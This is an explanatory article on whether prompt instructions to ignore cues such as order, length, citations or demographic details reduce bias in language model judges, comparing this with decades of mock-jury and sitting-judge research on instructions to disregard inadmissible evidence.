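# Do instructions to ignore information debias language model judges?

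## What an instruction to ignore asks for, and how to tell whether it worked

A language model judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and check other systems' output, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. The early evidence in their favour was strong. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

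Language model judges also react to *cues*, which are features of the input that should not affect the judgment, such as the length of an answer, its formatting, its place in the order, a label naming its source, or the race or gender of a candidate. The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt telling the judge to ignore the cue. Courts have long given jurors similar instructions. Testing whether the instruction works is harder than it seems, because a judge's verdicts can start to look fair while the cue still affects them.

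### How a language model judge reaches a verdict

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. To use it as a judge, someone writes a prompt containing the question, the answer or answers, the criteria and the form the verdict should take. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two and names the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading needs only one score per answer but may miss small differences between two answers. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can also distinguish a model that puts 55% on "yes" from one that puts 95% on it, though both answer "yes".

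The same arrangement works when the model judges a person instead of an answer, for example by saying "yes" or "no" to a loan application.

The pairwise judge prompt published by Zheng and colleagues is an early example of an instruction to ignore. It lists six qualities to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also instructs the judge not to let the order of the answers influence its decision and not to favour certain assistant names. The instruction on length reads, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." This is in some tension with the request to consider depth and detail, which take words. If a judge prefers a longer answer, the verdict alone doesn't show whether it credited the extra detail, as instructed, or the length itself. The prompt for single-answer grading lists the same six qualities but has no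 warning about length.

Researchers still use such instructions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told all fifteen models they tested to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants.

### Disregarding and limiting

American trial law separates two kinds of instruction that prompts for language model judges tend to conflate. Sklansky describes both in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2013). With an instruction to disregard, the court tells jurors to ignore something they have already heard or seen, because it turned out to be inadmissible. With a *limiting instruction*, the court lets jurors use a piece of evidence for one purpose but not for another.

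The hearsay rule produces many limiting instructions. Suppose a witness testifies that a mechanic told the driver his brakes were failing. Jurors may treat the remark as proof that someone had warned the driver, but not that the brakes were failing. Under the Ninth Circuit's *2.12 Evidence for Limited Purpose*, model wording for federal trial judges in the western United States, the judge names the permitted purpose and tells jurors to consider the evidence "only for that limited purpose and not for any other purpose".

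To obey a *disregard instruction*, which is an instruction to give a piece of information no weight, a judge or juror has to reach the verdict they would have reached without that information. To obey a limiting instruction, they have to let the information change one belief but not another.

The sentences about order, length and names in Zheng and colleagues' prompt are disregard instructions. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses five judge prompts that are increasingly strict about citations. The middle one gives a limiting instruction, telling the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish by themselves, and to "Consider those features only if they change task correctness or genuinely necessary information." The strictest one goes well beyond citations by ordering a tie whenever two answers reach the same correct conclusion,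 even if one supports it more fully or reasons more specifically.

A *bias-aware prompt* names a particular bias and warns against it. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, wrote one for each of seven biases. Their warning about authority describes a tendency to favour answers that cite academic sources or use scholarly language, whether or not the claims are true, and adds that an answer without citations may still be correct. Some of these prompts also contain a plain instruction to disregard information; the one about majority opinion tells the judge to "IGNORE any statements about what others believe or prefer". Unlike a bare "ignore this", a warning includes the direction in which the judge is likely to err. The judge can use that to correct itself, but it can also overcorrect.

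Which kind of instruction makes sense depends on the cue. The order of two answers never carries information about their quality, so a judge loses nothing by disregarding it. Zhao and colleagues describe citations as having a "dual status": a source label is irrelevant if the test is whether the final answer is correct, but it may be part of what the judge should reward if the test is whether a system can trace its claims to evidence. When citations are invented, a judge may also be right to mark an answer down for an implausible one. Lukassen and colleagues used invented citations and leave open whether the distrust they observed was bias or sound judgment.

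### What to compare the verdict with

A judge has ignored a cue if it gives the verdict it would have given without the cue. Jury researchers can't observe that verdict in a juror who has already heard the evidence, so they compare different groups of people. With a language model, researchers can delete the cue and ask again. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) did this with yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion. The model received each case with race and gender stated, and again with both removed and "they" in place of "he" or "she".

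The *blinded baseline* is the judgment the same judge gives when the cue is removed. Comparing against it tests whether the judge ignored the cue, not whether its judgment is correct, since a blinded judge can still prefer the worse answer. Some cues cannot be removed. One of two answers has to come first, so to test for the effect of order, researchers ask twice, swapping the answers, and count how often the same one wins. Every answer also has a length, so to test for the effect of length, they usually compare the original with a padded copy.

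Besides the baseline, a test of the instruction needs a condition in which the judge sees the cue without the instruction and one in which it sees both. Studies often lack one of the three. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. With the instruction about order in the prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 23.8%. The effect of order remained, but we can't tell whether the instruction reduced it, or by how much, because they ran no version without the instruction.

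Yin and colleagues have the other two conditions but no blinded baseline. Their standard prompt already includes an instruction to avoid any potential bias, so they compare a general reminder with a specific one. In their tests of citations, confident phrasing and formatting, the cue is always attached to the wrong answer, and they count how often the judge picks the right one. A judge that started penalizing answers for citations would score very well on this measure, even though it wasn't ignoring them.

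Lukassen and colleagues placed fake citations on the better answer in some pairs and on the worse answer in others. Eight of their judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. If the study had tested only citations on the worse answer, they would have seemed to make these judges more accurate.

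A judge's verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts a second time, Claude Haiku 5.5 reversed 9.3% of its verdicts on one of their two sets of questions. They therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the cue is present. If 12% change with the cue and 9% change on repetition, the cue accounts for roughly 3 percentage points.

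### Four measures

The simplest measure is the *gap between groups*, which is the average score for one group minus the average score for another on otherwise identical cases. It needs no blinded baseline, and it measures the kind of difference in treatment that discrimination law tends to address.

The *mean absolute distance from the blinded baseline* is stricter. It is the average, across cases, of the absolute difference between the judge's score with the cue and its score without it. A case that moved up therefore cannot cancel one that moved down, but the measure does not show direction, and random variation inflates it. Christian and Mazor noticed that GPT-4.1 returned different probabilities for the same prompt, so they averaged 50 calls to reduce this variation.

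*Resolution* is a judge's ability to pick the better of two answers when the difference is real but moderate. Zhao and colleagues test it with pairs in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion and one leaves out a supporting step. One question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, but only one includes the fact that links the Black Seminoles to the community living there. The weaker answer is the one with citations. Resolution is then

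share of pairs won by the better answer − share won by the worse answer.

Ties count for neither side. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 90 of 100 pairs, picks the worse in 4, and calls 6 ties. Its resolution is 90 − 4, or 86 points. If a stricter prompt changes these counts to 40, 0 and 60, the judge no longer chooses the worse answer for its citations, but its resolution drops to 40. A tie is the correct verdict when two answers differ only in decoration, so a rise in ties is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of pairs were tied.

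The *share of influence left* is a calculation made for this text, and none of the works named above reports it. It puts the three conditions into one ratio:

(exposed and instructed − never exposed) ÷ (exposed and not instructed − never exposed).

Its use is that it applies equally to a model's scores and to the conviction rates of mock juries. Take an answer that a judge scores at 6 out of 10 when it has no citation and at 8 when someone adds a fake one. The citation is worth 2 points. What the instruction has done depends on the score that follows it:

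| Score with the citation and the instruction | Share of influence left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | The cue has lost its influence |
| 7 | 0.5 | Half of the influence remains |
| 8 | 1 | The instruction has had no effect |
| 9 | 1.5 | Backfire |
| 5 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

*Backfire* means that the instruction makes the cue more influential, so the share rises above 1. *Overcorrection* means that the judgment passes the blinded baseline and errs in the opposite direction, so the share falls below 0. The share is unreliable when the cue had little influence without the instruction. If the citation had moved the score only from 6 to 6.1, a chance drift to 6.2 with the instruction would give a share of 2.

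### Why a closed gap is not enough

These measures can disagree badly about the same set of answers, as a small invented example shows. Christian and Mazor record answers as the *log-odds* of "yes", the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, +1 to about 73%, +3 to about 95%, and −1 to about 27%.

Suppose a model scores two loan applications without being told the applicant's group. It gives the first +1, a "yes", and the second −1, a "no". The experimenter then states the applicant's group, A or B, and afterwards adds an instruction to ignore it.

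| | Blinded | Group A, no instruction | Group B, no instruction | Group A, instructed | Group B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Second application | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Without the instruction, group A averages 0.5 and group B averages 0, so the gap is 0.5. The four answers are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 away from their baselines, so their mean distance is 0.25. With the instruction, the two groups receive identical scores, so the gap is 0. But every answer is now 2 away from its baseline, eight times the earlier mean distance, and the answer on the second application has changed from "no" to "yes" for both groups.

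The share of influence left depends here on which quantity is measured. For the gap between the groups, it is 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0, a complete success. For group A's average score, which the blinded model would put at 0, it is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, a severe backfire. For group B's average score, it is undefined because the denominator is 0: stating the group had no effect before the instruction was added. Anyone who reports such a ratio has to say which quantity it describes.

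Both results are true of the same answers. The model treats the two groups alike, which may be all an applicant can ask of it, but it also approves a loan it would have refused if it had never learned the applicant's group. Christian and Mazor found a milder form of this in two real models, where instructions about race and gender mostly narrowed the gaps while moving the answers further from the blinded ones. A closed gap does not show that the model ignored the information, because a model that answered "yes" for everyone would also close every gap.

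## How well jurors and judges disregard evidence when told to

American courts presume that jurors obey instructions to disregard evidence, but some of the country's best-known judges have not believed this. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers know the idea to be "unmitigated fiction" (quoted in Sklansky). Researchers have been testing it on mock juries since the 1950s. In some studies the jurors obeyed completely, while in others the instruction backfired. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons.

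### The three-condition design

In a mock-jury experiment, participants read, hear or watch a fictional trial and then give a verdict. Each participant gets one of several versions, which are identical except for one piece of evidence and what the judge says about it. A full test has three groups: one never receives the evidence, one receives it and may use it, and one receives it but is told by the judge to disregard it. Comparing the groups' conviction rates can show that instructed jurors convicted more often than jurors who never received the evidence, but it can't show which instructed jurors disobeyed.

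In 1997, Kassin and Sommers tested whether college students could disregard evidence when told to, in an experiment that *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes in detail. The students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, and 24% of the students convicted. Others also read that he had incriminated himself in a recorded telephone call. When the judge admitted the recording over the defence's objection, 79% convicted. When the judge told them to disregard it because the police had no warrant, 55% convicted. The share of influence left is (55 − 24) ÷ (79 − 24), or 0.56, so the instruction removed a little under half of the recording's effect. In another group, which heard that the tape was too inaudible to rely on, 24% convicted, giving a share of 0.

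Many studies leave out a group that hears the evidence and is allowed to use it. Sklansky says they are like a drug trial that compares treated patients only with people who were never ill. Such a trial can show whether the drug cures everyone completely, but not whether it helps. Similarly, these studies can show that an instruction didn't work perfectly, but not whether it reduced the evidence's influence.

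### The Chicago insurance experiment

The best-known case of backfire is also one of the earliest. In the 1950s the University of Chicago's jury project played tape recordings of mock trials to people on jury duty, who then deliberated as a jury. Broeder (1959), in *The University of Chicago Jury Project*, reports a case about a car accident. The plaintiff, a forty-year-old stenographer, was hurt when the car she was riding in collided with the defendant's. Whether a driver is insured has no bearing on whether he drove carelessly, and the rules of evidence keep insurance out of that question. The researchers varied what the jurors heard about it:

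| What the jury heard | Average award |
|---|---|
| The defendant says he has no insurance; nobody objects | $33,000 |
| The defendant says he has insurance; nobody objects | $37,000 |
| The defendant says he has insurance; his lawyer objects and the judge tells the jury to disregard it | $46,000 |

The $33,000 figure is not a true baseline, because those juries heard that the defendant had no insurance and may have held the award down knowing he would have to pay it himself. If it is used as the baseline anyway, the share of influence left is (46 − 33) ÷ (37 − 33), or 3.25, a large backfire. *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions* (Tanford, 1990) repeats the three figures but describes the $33,000 group as having heard no evidence of insurance, which makes the experiment seem better controlled than it was.

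The share depends on what a jury that heard nothing about insurance would have awarded, which nobody knows. It is 5.5 if that award was $35,000 and about 2.3 if it was $30,000. Some jurors would probably have assumed that the driver was insured anyway. Diamond and colleagues studied videotaped deliberations from fifty real civil trials in Arizona and found that jurors often speculated about insurance that no one had mentioned. The $9,000 difference between the instructed juries and the juries that heard about the insurance without objection does not depend on the unknown award, so it is the better number to quote.

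Broeder's evidence for a backfire is still weak. Only thirty juries heard the case, about ten per version if they were divided evenly, and Broeder gives no significance test for the difference. Making the defendant's fault clear instead of slightly doubtful changed the average award by $7,000, so the supposed backfire is not much larger than the effect of an ordinary change in the evidence. The instruction also came together with the lawyer's objection. Broeder thought the "fuss" had drawn attention to the insurance, but the study didn't separate the judge's part in it from the lawyer's. Reinard and Reynolds (1978) later found that sensational testimony swayed mock jurors only if a lawyer objected to it, whether or not the judge upheld the objection. This suggests that the backfire came more from the objection than from the instruction.

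### Prior convictions and limiting instructions

Many limiting instructions concern a defendant's criminal record. If the defendant testifies, jurors are often allowed to use the record to decide whether to believe him, but not to infer that he probably broke the law this time because he had before. Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, told mock jurors to use a prior conviction only to judge credibility. The jurors used it to decide on guilt, but it did not change their ratings of the defendant's credibility.

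This is stronger than a finding that the evidence still mattered, because it shows that the evidence affected a judgment it wasn't supposed to affect. But Wissler and Saks had no group that heard about the conviction without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction reduced how much jurors relied on the conviction. Their jurors also answered without deliberating, and said whether they thought the defendant was guilty, which is slightly different from how they would vote.

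An earlier study at the London School of Economics had the opposite result. In both a rape case and a theft case, Cornish and Sealy (1973) found that a prior conviction made mock jurors readier to convict only if it was for a similar offence, and that an instruction to disregard it removed the effect. According to Sklansky, later authors have variously described the study as showing that the instruction worked in only one of the two cases, that it helped slightly, and that it did nothing. He suspects that scholars, like jurors, tend to fit new evidence to the story they already believe.

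Some limiting instructions fail because they don't distinguish the forbidden use of evidence from the permitted one. Greene and Dodge (1995) gave mock jurors a summary of a bank robbery and told some of them that they could use the defendant's record only to the extent that it helped identify the robber. The instruction had no significant effect on convictions. But a juror could follow it and still reason that the defendant had committed a crime before and was therefore probably the robber, which is the inference that the rule limiting such evidence exists to prevent.

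The direction of the evidence may also matter. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, collected verdicts from 288 mock jurors before and after deliberation, with inadmissible evidence that favoured either conviction or acquittal. Sklansky summarizes the result as jurors obeying the instruction when the evidence helped the prosecution and disobeying it when the evidence helped the defence. Wistrich and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that the instruction had no effect on either kind of evidence. Both descriptions can be right, because if the prosecution's evidence never moved the verdicts, instructed jurors would match those who had not heard it even if the instruction did nothing. The share of the evidence's influence that remains after the instruction would then be undefined, which is another reason to include a group that is free to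 use the evidence.

### The pooled results, and how often instructions backfire

Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favoured, and some of that effect remained after an instruction to disregard it, whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence. These results were milder than their prediction that the instructions would be ineffective and counterproductive. In the passage that Sklansky quotes, they call the remaining effect small but "quite robust". On Sklansky's reading, the instructions reduced the influence of the evidence on average without eliminating it, which would put the typical share of influence left between 0 and 1.

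An average in that range means that backfire is not the usual result, though some individual studies find it. Sklansky lists 33 published mock-jury studies with a one-line result for each. Five of these one-line results describe a backfire, including the one for the Chicago experiment. Ten describe instructions that jurors violated or that had no effect. Most of the rest report at least partial compliance, often only under certain conditions, such as a serious charge or a particular kind of juror. Overcorrection is rarer still. The closest case in his list is Freedman and colleagues (1998), who found that news coverage before the trial did not raise conviction rates and that coverage followed by a warning to disregard it lowered them slightly.

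These counts are rough. Wistrich and colleagues and Sklansky each report that the instruction backfired in one of two papers by Sarah Tanford and Michele Cox on past perjury convictions and only failed in the other, but they disagree about which paper showed the backfire. At least one of the five backfires followed a very odd instruction. In Wolf and Montgomery (1977), the judge excluded a police officer's account of a stakeout on the ground that the stakeout "did not legally extend to" what he had seen of the defendant. Jurors ignored the testimony when the judge merely ruled it inadmissible, but used it when he admonished them to disregard it. The admonition may have drawn their attention to the testimony, but they may also have seen no sense in the ruling.

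Steblay and colleagues found that contested evidence has a marked effect on verdicts when the judge admits it, apparently because the dispute emphasizes it. How well an instruction appears to work therefore depends on which uninstructed group the researchers chose for comparison. Kassin and Sommers compared their instructed students with students who had read of an objection and seen the judge overrule it. If the dispute made the recording more influential, that comparison makes the instruction look more effective than it was. The Chicago researchers compared their instructed juries with juries that heard no objection, which would make the instruction look less effective. Had they included a version in which the lawyer objected and the judge overruled him, those juries might also have awarded $46,000, and the instruction would have appeared to have no effect rather than to backfire.

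### What jurors say about their own compliance

Broeder reports that the instruction kept the Chicago juries that received it from talking about insurance while they deliberated. But these juries also gave the highest awards, so someone who only listened to their deliberations would have wrongly concluded that the instruction worked.

The mock jurors that Hastie and colleagues observed in 1983 appeared to follow instructions to disregard evidence, though the researchers warned that juries may be unusually well behaved when social scientists are watching. Carretta and Moreland (1983) found that mock jurors reminded one another to set an inadmissible wiretap aside. Their verdicts indicated that the instruction did reduce their use of the wiretap, especially after they had deliberated.

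Jurors' stated beliefs can also make them look less obedient than they are. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard testimony changed the verdicts of deliberating jurors but not their personal beliefs about the defendant. A juror who still thinks the defendant did it, but votes to acquit because the admissible evidence falls short, has done what the court asked. Studies that ask jurors only whether the defendant is guilty would count that juror as disobeying the instruction. Verdicts are a better measure of obedience, partly because, as Wistrich and colleagues point out, people often don't notice that information has affected their judgment.

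### Sitting judges

Judges have legal training, years of practice and presumably more respect than jurors for the rules of evidence. Courts generally assume that judges deciding a case without a jury can disregard inadmissible evidence. Wistrich and colleagues tested this at five judicial conferences, where 265 sitting judges filled in anonymous questionnaires about invented cases. Some judges read a case without the inadmissible information. Others read the same case with it, and either saw a reminder that it was inadmissible or decided for themselves whether to admit it.

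| Information to set aside | Decision measured | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Mean damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Mean damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's privileged talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
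| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Mean damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts given under a cooperation agreement | Mean sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found probable cause | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement case concerned a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judge had to set only the damages. Before the trial, the judge had tried to help the parties settle and, in some versions, had heard the plaintiff's demand. The materials stated that settlement talks are not admissible. Even so, a low demand lowered the awards and a high one raised them, and both differences were statistically significant. The means overstate the effect because a few large awards inflate them. The median fell from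 $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. The means of the two groups that heard no figure also differed by nearly $600,000, although their cases were almost identical, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In the privilege case, a freelance consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. Thirty-six judges also heard a tape on which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit, and 24 of them ruled that the tape was privileged and that they could not use it. Those 24 still found for the consultant about half as often as judges who did not know about the tape. Several judges seem to have foreseen this problem, as they wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case.

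In the sexual-assault case, judges had to decide whether a student had consented at a fraternity party. Arizona law made her sexual history inadmissible, and 35 of the 48 judges who read about it excluded it. The judges who excluded it had a conviction rate 29 points lower than those who had not read it. An earlier version given to judges elsewhere had shown no effect, because only 12% convicted even without the history and the rate had little room to fall. The researchers therefore strengthened the prosecution's case for this version.

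Of the failures to disregard evidence, the one involving old convictions has the weakest support. The plaintiff had injured his arm on a defective machine, and years earlier he had swindled elderly people out of their savings. Judges who excluded his record awarded 12% less on average, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.075).

The sentencing case involved few judges, but its result was unusually clear. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had agreed to help prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. He revealed that he had helped his cousin make the drug, and that the cousin's fifteen-year-old girlfriend often tried out the batches. Twelve judges who did not know what he had revealed all gave the minimum sentence of 78 months. The study excluded a thirteenth, who had gone below the minimum. Of the thirteen judges who learned what he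 had revealed and refused to consider it, seven went above the minimum.

The judges did well in the two remaining cases. In one, a police officer at a concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to let him search the boot, and others decided whether to admit the ten pounds of methamphetamine and the murder weapon he had found there. About a quarter of each group thought he had good enough grounds. This surprised the researchers, because people who know how events turned out nearly always find them more predictable than they were. In the other case, a robbery, the judges who saw the suspect's confession had good reason to think him guilty, because it contained a detail that the police had not told him. They were hardly more likely to convict him than the judges who never saw it.

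Neither result proves that the information had no influence. With groups of this size, the search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 21% chance of detecting one of 10. The authors also say that the confession may have affected how the judges saw the facts, and that the judges may have compensated by demanding stronger proof. Judges who did this would reach the right conviction rate without ignoring the confession. The authors doubt that the judges just take constitutional rules more seriously, since attorney-client privilege matters to judges too. They suggest instead that the judges were more careful where a higher court was more likely to reverse them, but say that testing this would require more data.

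### Is a partly effective instruction good enough?

Sklansky thinks that lawyers and psychologists have been too quick to dismiss these instructions. Courts ask jurors only not to use the evidence, he says, not to forget it, which nobody can do on command. The law often assumes that people can base a decision on some facts and leave others aside. He also argues that the instructions don't have to work perfectly. Trials are full of error, so an instruction should be judged by whether it leaves more error than courts already tolerate. It may be enough that jurors stop giving the evidence too much weight, if the rule excluding it exists to make verdicts accurate. Some rules instead exist to encourage conduct outside court, such as speaking frankly to a lawyer, and for those an instruction may be enough if it removes most of the evidence's value to the other side.

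Besides the missing comparison groups and badly worded instructions, he objects that most studies skip deliberation, which seems to help, and that some treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that the instruction did nothing. He also suspects publication bias. Studies in which the instruction worked may be less likely to be published, since the striking result in this field is that people remain biased. This is plausible, but he has no direct measurement of it. Steblay and colleagues calculated that it would take a large number of unpublished null results to cancel their findings, which suggests that the evidence does still influence jurors after the instruction.

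The mock-jury data, from the pooled results, the London study and the study by Kassin and Sommers, support his claim that instructions usually have some effect. They give less support to the idea that the remaining influence of the evidence is tolerable. In the murder case, the instruction about the missing warrant lowered the conviction rate by 24 percentage points but left it 31 points above the rate among students who never read about the recording. That gap would be negligible only if the level of background error were very high.

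The judges' results count more heavily against Sklansky, though Wistrich and colleagues had no randomly chosen group that was free to use the information. The closest substitute is the judges who ruled it admissible. In the privilege case, 25% of them found for the plaintiff, compared with 29.2% of those who excluded the tape and 55.6% of those who never heard it, so the share of influence left is about 0.86. In the sexual-assault case, 7.7% of the judges who admitted the history convicted, and the share is about 0.7. These estimates are very loose because they rest on twelve judges in the first case and thirteen in the second, who probably admitted the evidence because they found it persuasive. In neither case did their verdicts differ significantly from those of the judges who excluded it. But if the estimates are anywhere near right, excluding the tape removed little of its value to the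 studio, and the privilege would fall short even of Sklansky's more modest standard.

He accepts that some evidence is too powerful for an instruction to counteract, and that it is hard to know which. The Supreme Court has put involuntary confessions in that category. Kassin and Sukel (1997) found that mock jurors failed to disregard an inadmissible confession, but the judges in Arizona were most successful at disregarding a confession.

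## Why disregard instructions fail in people, and which versions work better

In Kassin and Sommers's experiment, students disregarded a recording completely when the judge called it inaudible, but only partly when the judge said the police had no warrant. Any explanation of why disregard instructions fail must also account for why they sometimes work. Psychologists have proposed several reasons for the failures. Trying to suppress a thought may keep it active, or people may resist being told what to think. The evidence may already have changed how they understand the rest of the case, or they may believe justice requires them to use it. Even jurors who want to comply may misjudge how much the evidence has swayed them.

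### Ironic processes

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to try not to think of a white bear. As Wistrich and colleagues recount, the students thought of one more than once a minute anyway. Trying to suppress the thought also made it more frequent in a later session, when they no longer had to.

Wegner's *ironic process theory*, published in 1994, holds that suppressing a thought takes two mental processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about. The other checks whether the forbidden thought has come back. Checking is automatic and takes almost no effort, but it keeps the thought easy to bring to mind, because people can't check for a thought without having some idea of it. The search usually succeeds when people have attention to spare. Under *mental load*, such as a deadline or a number to memorize, the search falters while the checking continues,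 and the forbidden thought comes to mind. A juror following complicated testimony seems to be under this kind of load.

In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) pooled 31 studies that compared people trying to suppress a thought with people trying to concentrate on it. They report the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that the thought was more frequent, or came to mind more easily, in the people suppressing it.

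| When researchers measured the thought | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without mental load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under mental load | +0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression (rebound) | +0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

Without load, suppression worked very well. Under load, people suppressing the thought had it more than people trying to think about it. Afterwards there was a small rebound, which researchers have since looked for in language models. The rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero once Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, though they warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary this much. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that the effect ran the opposite way in 46% of the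 cases they analysed, and suspects publication bias.

The result under load remained after the correction, but it comes from only a few studies, most of which did not assign the load at random. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* offers another explanation, which is that the extra task makes people switch back and forth, and the switching itself may disrupt suppression.

In a different kind of experiment, suppression can even cause forgetting. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try not to think of the second. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* pooled 120 such studies and found that suppression lowered later recall by about 6%. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people practised suppressing their fears, and three months later the fears were still less vivid than before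 the training.

These experiments are only weak evidence about juries. Wang and colleagues excluded studies whose control group could think about anything, but a juror who has had no instruction is more like someone thinking freely than someone concentrating on the evidence. Thinking about evidence is also different from relying on it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) cites research closer to the jury setting, in which people under heavier mental load responded more to inadmissible evidence in a Stroop task, which measures how much a word's meaning distracts people from naming the colour of its ink. This task also measures attention rather than verdicts.

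In Kassin and Sommers's experiment, the judge's reason for excluding the evidence made a difference of 31 percentage points. This suggests that ironic processes are not the main reason these instructions fail, since jurors had to suppress the same thought whichever reason the judge gave.

### Reactance

People who feel that someone is restricting their freedom often want the forbidden option more. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this *reactance* in 1966. On this theory, a juror told to disregard evidence sees the instruction as interference with her job of weighing it, and reasserts her freedom by paying it more attention. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who supported a position largely turned against it when told they had "no choice" but to agree.

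If people disregard such instructions out of reactance, a more forceful instruction should work worse. The usual example from jury research is Wolf and Montgomery's 1977 experiment, in which admonishing jurors to ignore testimony increased its influence, though perhaps only by drawing attention to it.

In *Taming the white bear*, Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023) varied the pressure to suppress a thought. They asked 108 students to write down their thoughts for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. They also told some students to "feel free" if they needed to think of one. Each student had to remember a one-digit or nine-digit number. With nine digits to remember, students thought of the bear 6.00 times on average after the ordinary instruction and 3.19 times after the softer one. With one digit, the averages were 3.19 and 2.77, which were not significantly different.

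So permission to fail removed the effect of the load, which ironic process theory does not obviously predict. The students may have been trying less hard, and on Wegner's account people who try less should do less of the checking that keeps a thought active. A check with 40 students found no difference in reported effort, but a larger one with 339 found that students reported less effort after the softer instruction (an average of 4.53 out of 9) than after the ordinary one (5.23). A judge can hardly tell jurors to feel free to use inadmissible evidence, and the students in this experiment had no verdict to reach, but the result suggests that a calm instruction is more likely to work than a stern one.

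The tape of a client's conversation with his lawyer still seems to have affected the decisions of judges who had ruled it privileged. Reactance cannot explain this, because the judges had made the ruling themselves and had no one to resist.

### Evidence already built into a story

The psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington developed the *story model* of jury decisions in the 1980s and early 1990s. According to this model, jurors combine the evidence with their general knowledge to form a story of what happened. They then learn the legal definitions from the judge and look for the verdict that fits the story. The story also affects how they interpret the rest of the evidence, especially if it is ambiguous.

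Wistrich and colleagues illustrate the second kind of influence with a paragraph about arranging things in piles and not doing too many at once. It makes little sense until readers learn its title, "washing clothes", and then they can no longer read it as they did before. Similarly, a juror who hears that a defendant has confessed may come to see his nervousness as a sign of guilt. To fully obey an instruction to disregard the confession, she would also have to return to her earlier view of his nervousness.

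The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a possible example from Jonathan Casper, a political scientist at Northwestern University. His mock jurors decided whether people should receive damages from the police for an illegal search. They awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when they knew the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the result. The judge's order to ignore the result did not seem to help. The discovery may have made the officers' suspicions look reasonable in hindsight, which would fit the story model. But a juror could also think the search was plainly illegal and still not want to give money to a wrongdoer.

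Sklansky accepts that jurors think in stories but argues that disregard instructions can still work. He says jurors already choose what their story has to explain. For example, they do not try to account for the courtroom furniture. They also revise the story throughout a trial as new evidence comes in, and dropping an item may be no harder than adding one. Kassin and Sommers's results support him, since the students who disregarded the inaudible recording had already read about it.

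Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan's experiment is also some evidence against the story account. The account predicts that inadmissible evidence will change how strong jurors think the admissible evidence is, but in the experiment it did not. The account may still explain why instructions fail in long trials, where jurors can build on a piece of evidence for days before a judge excludes it.

### The wish to reach a just verdict

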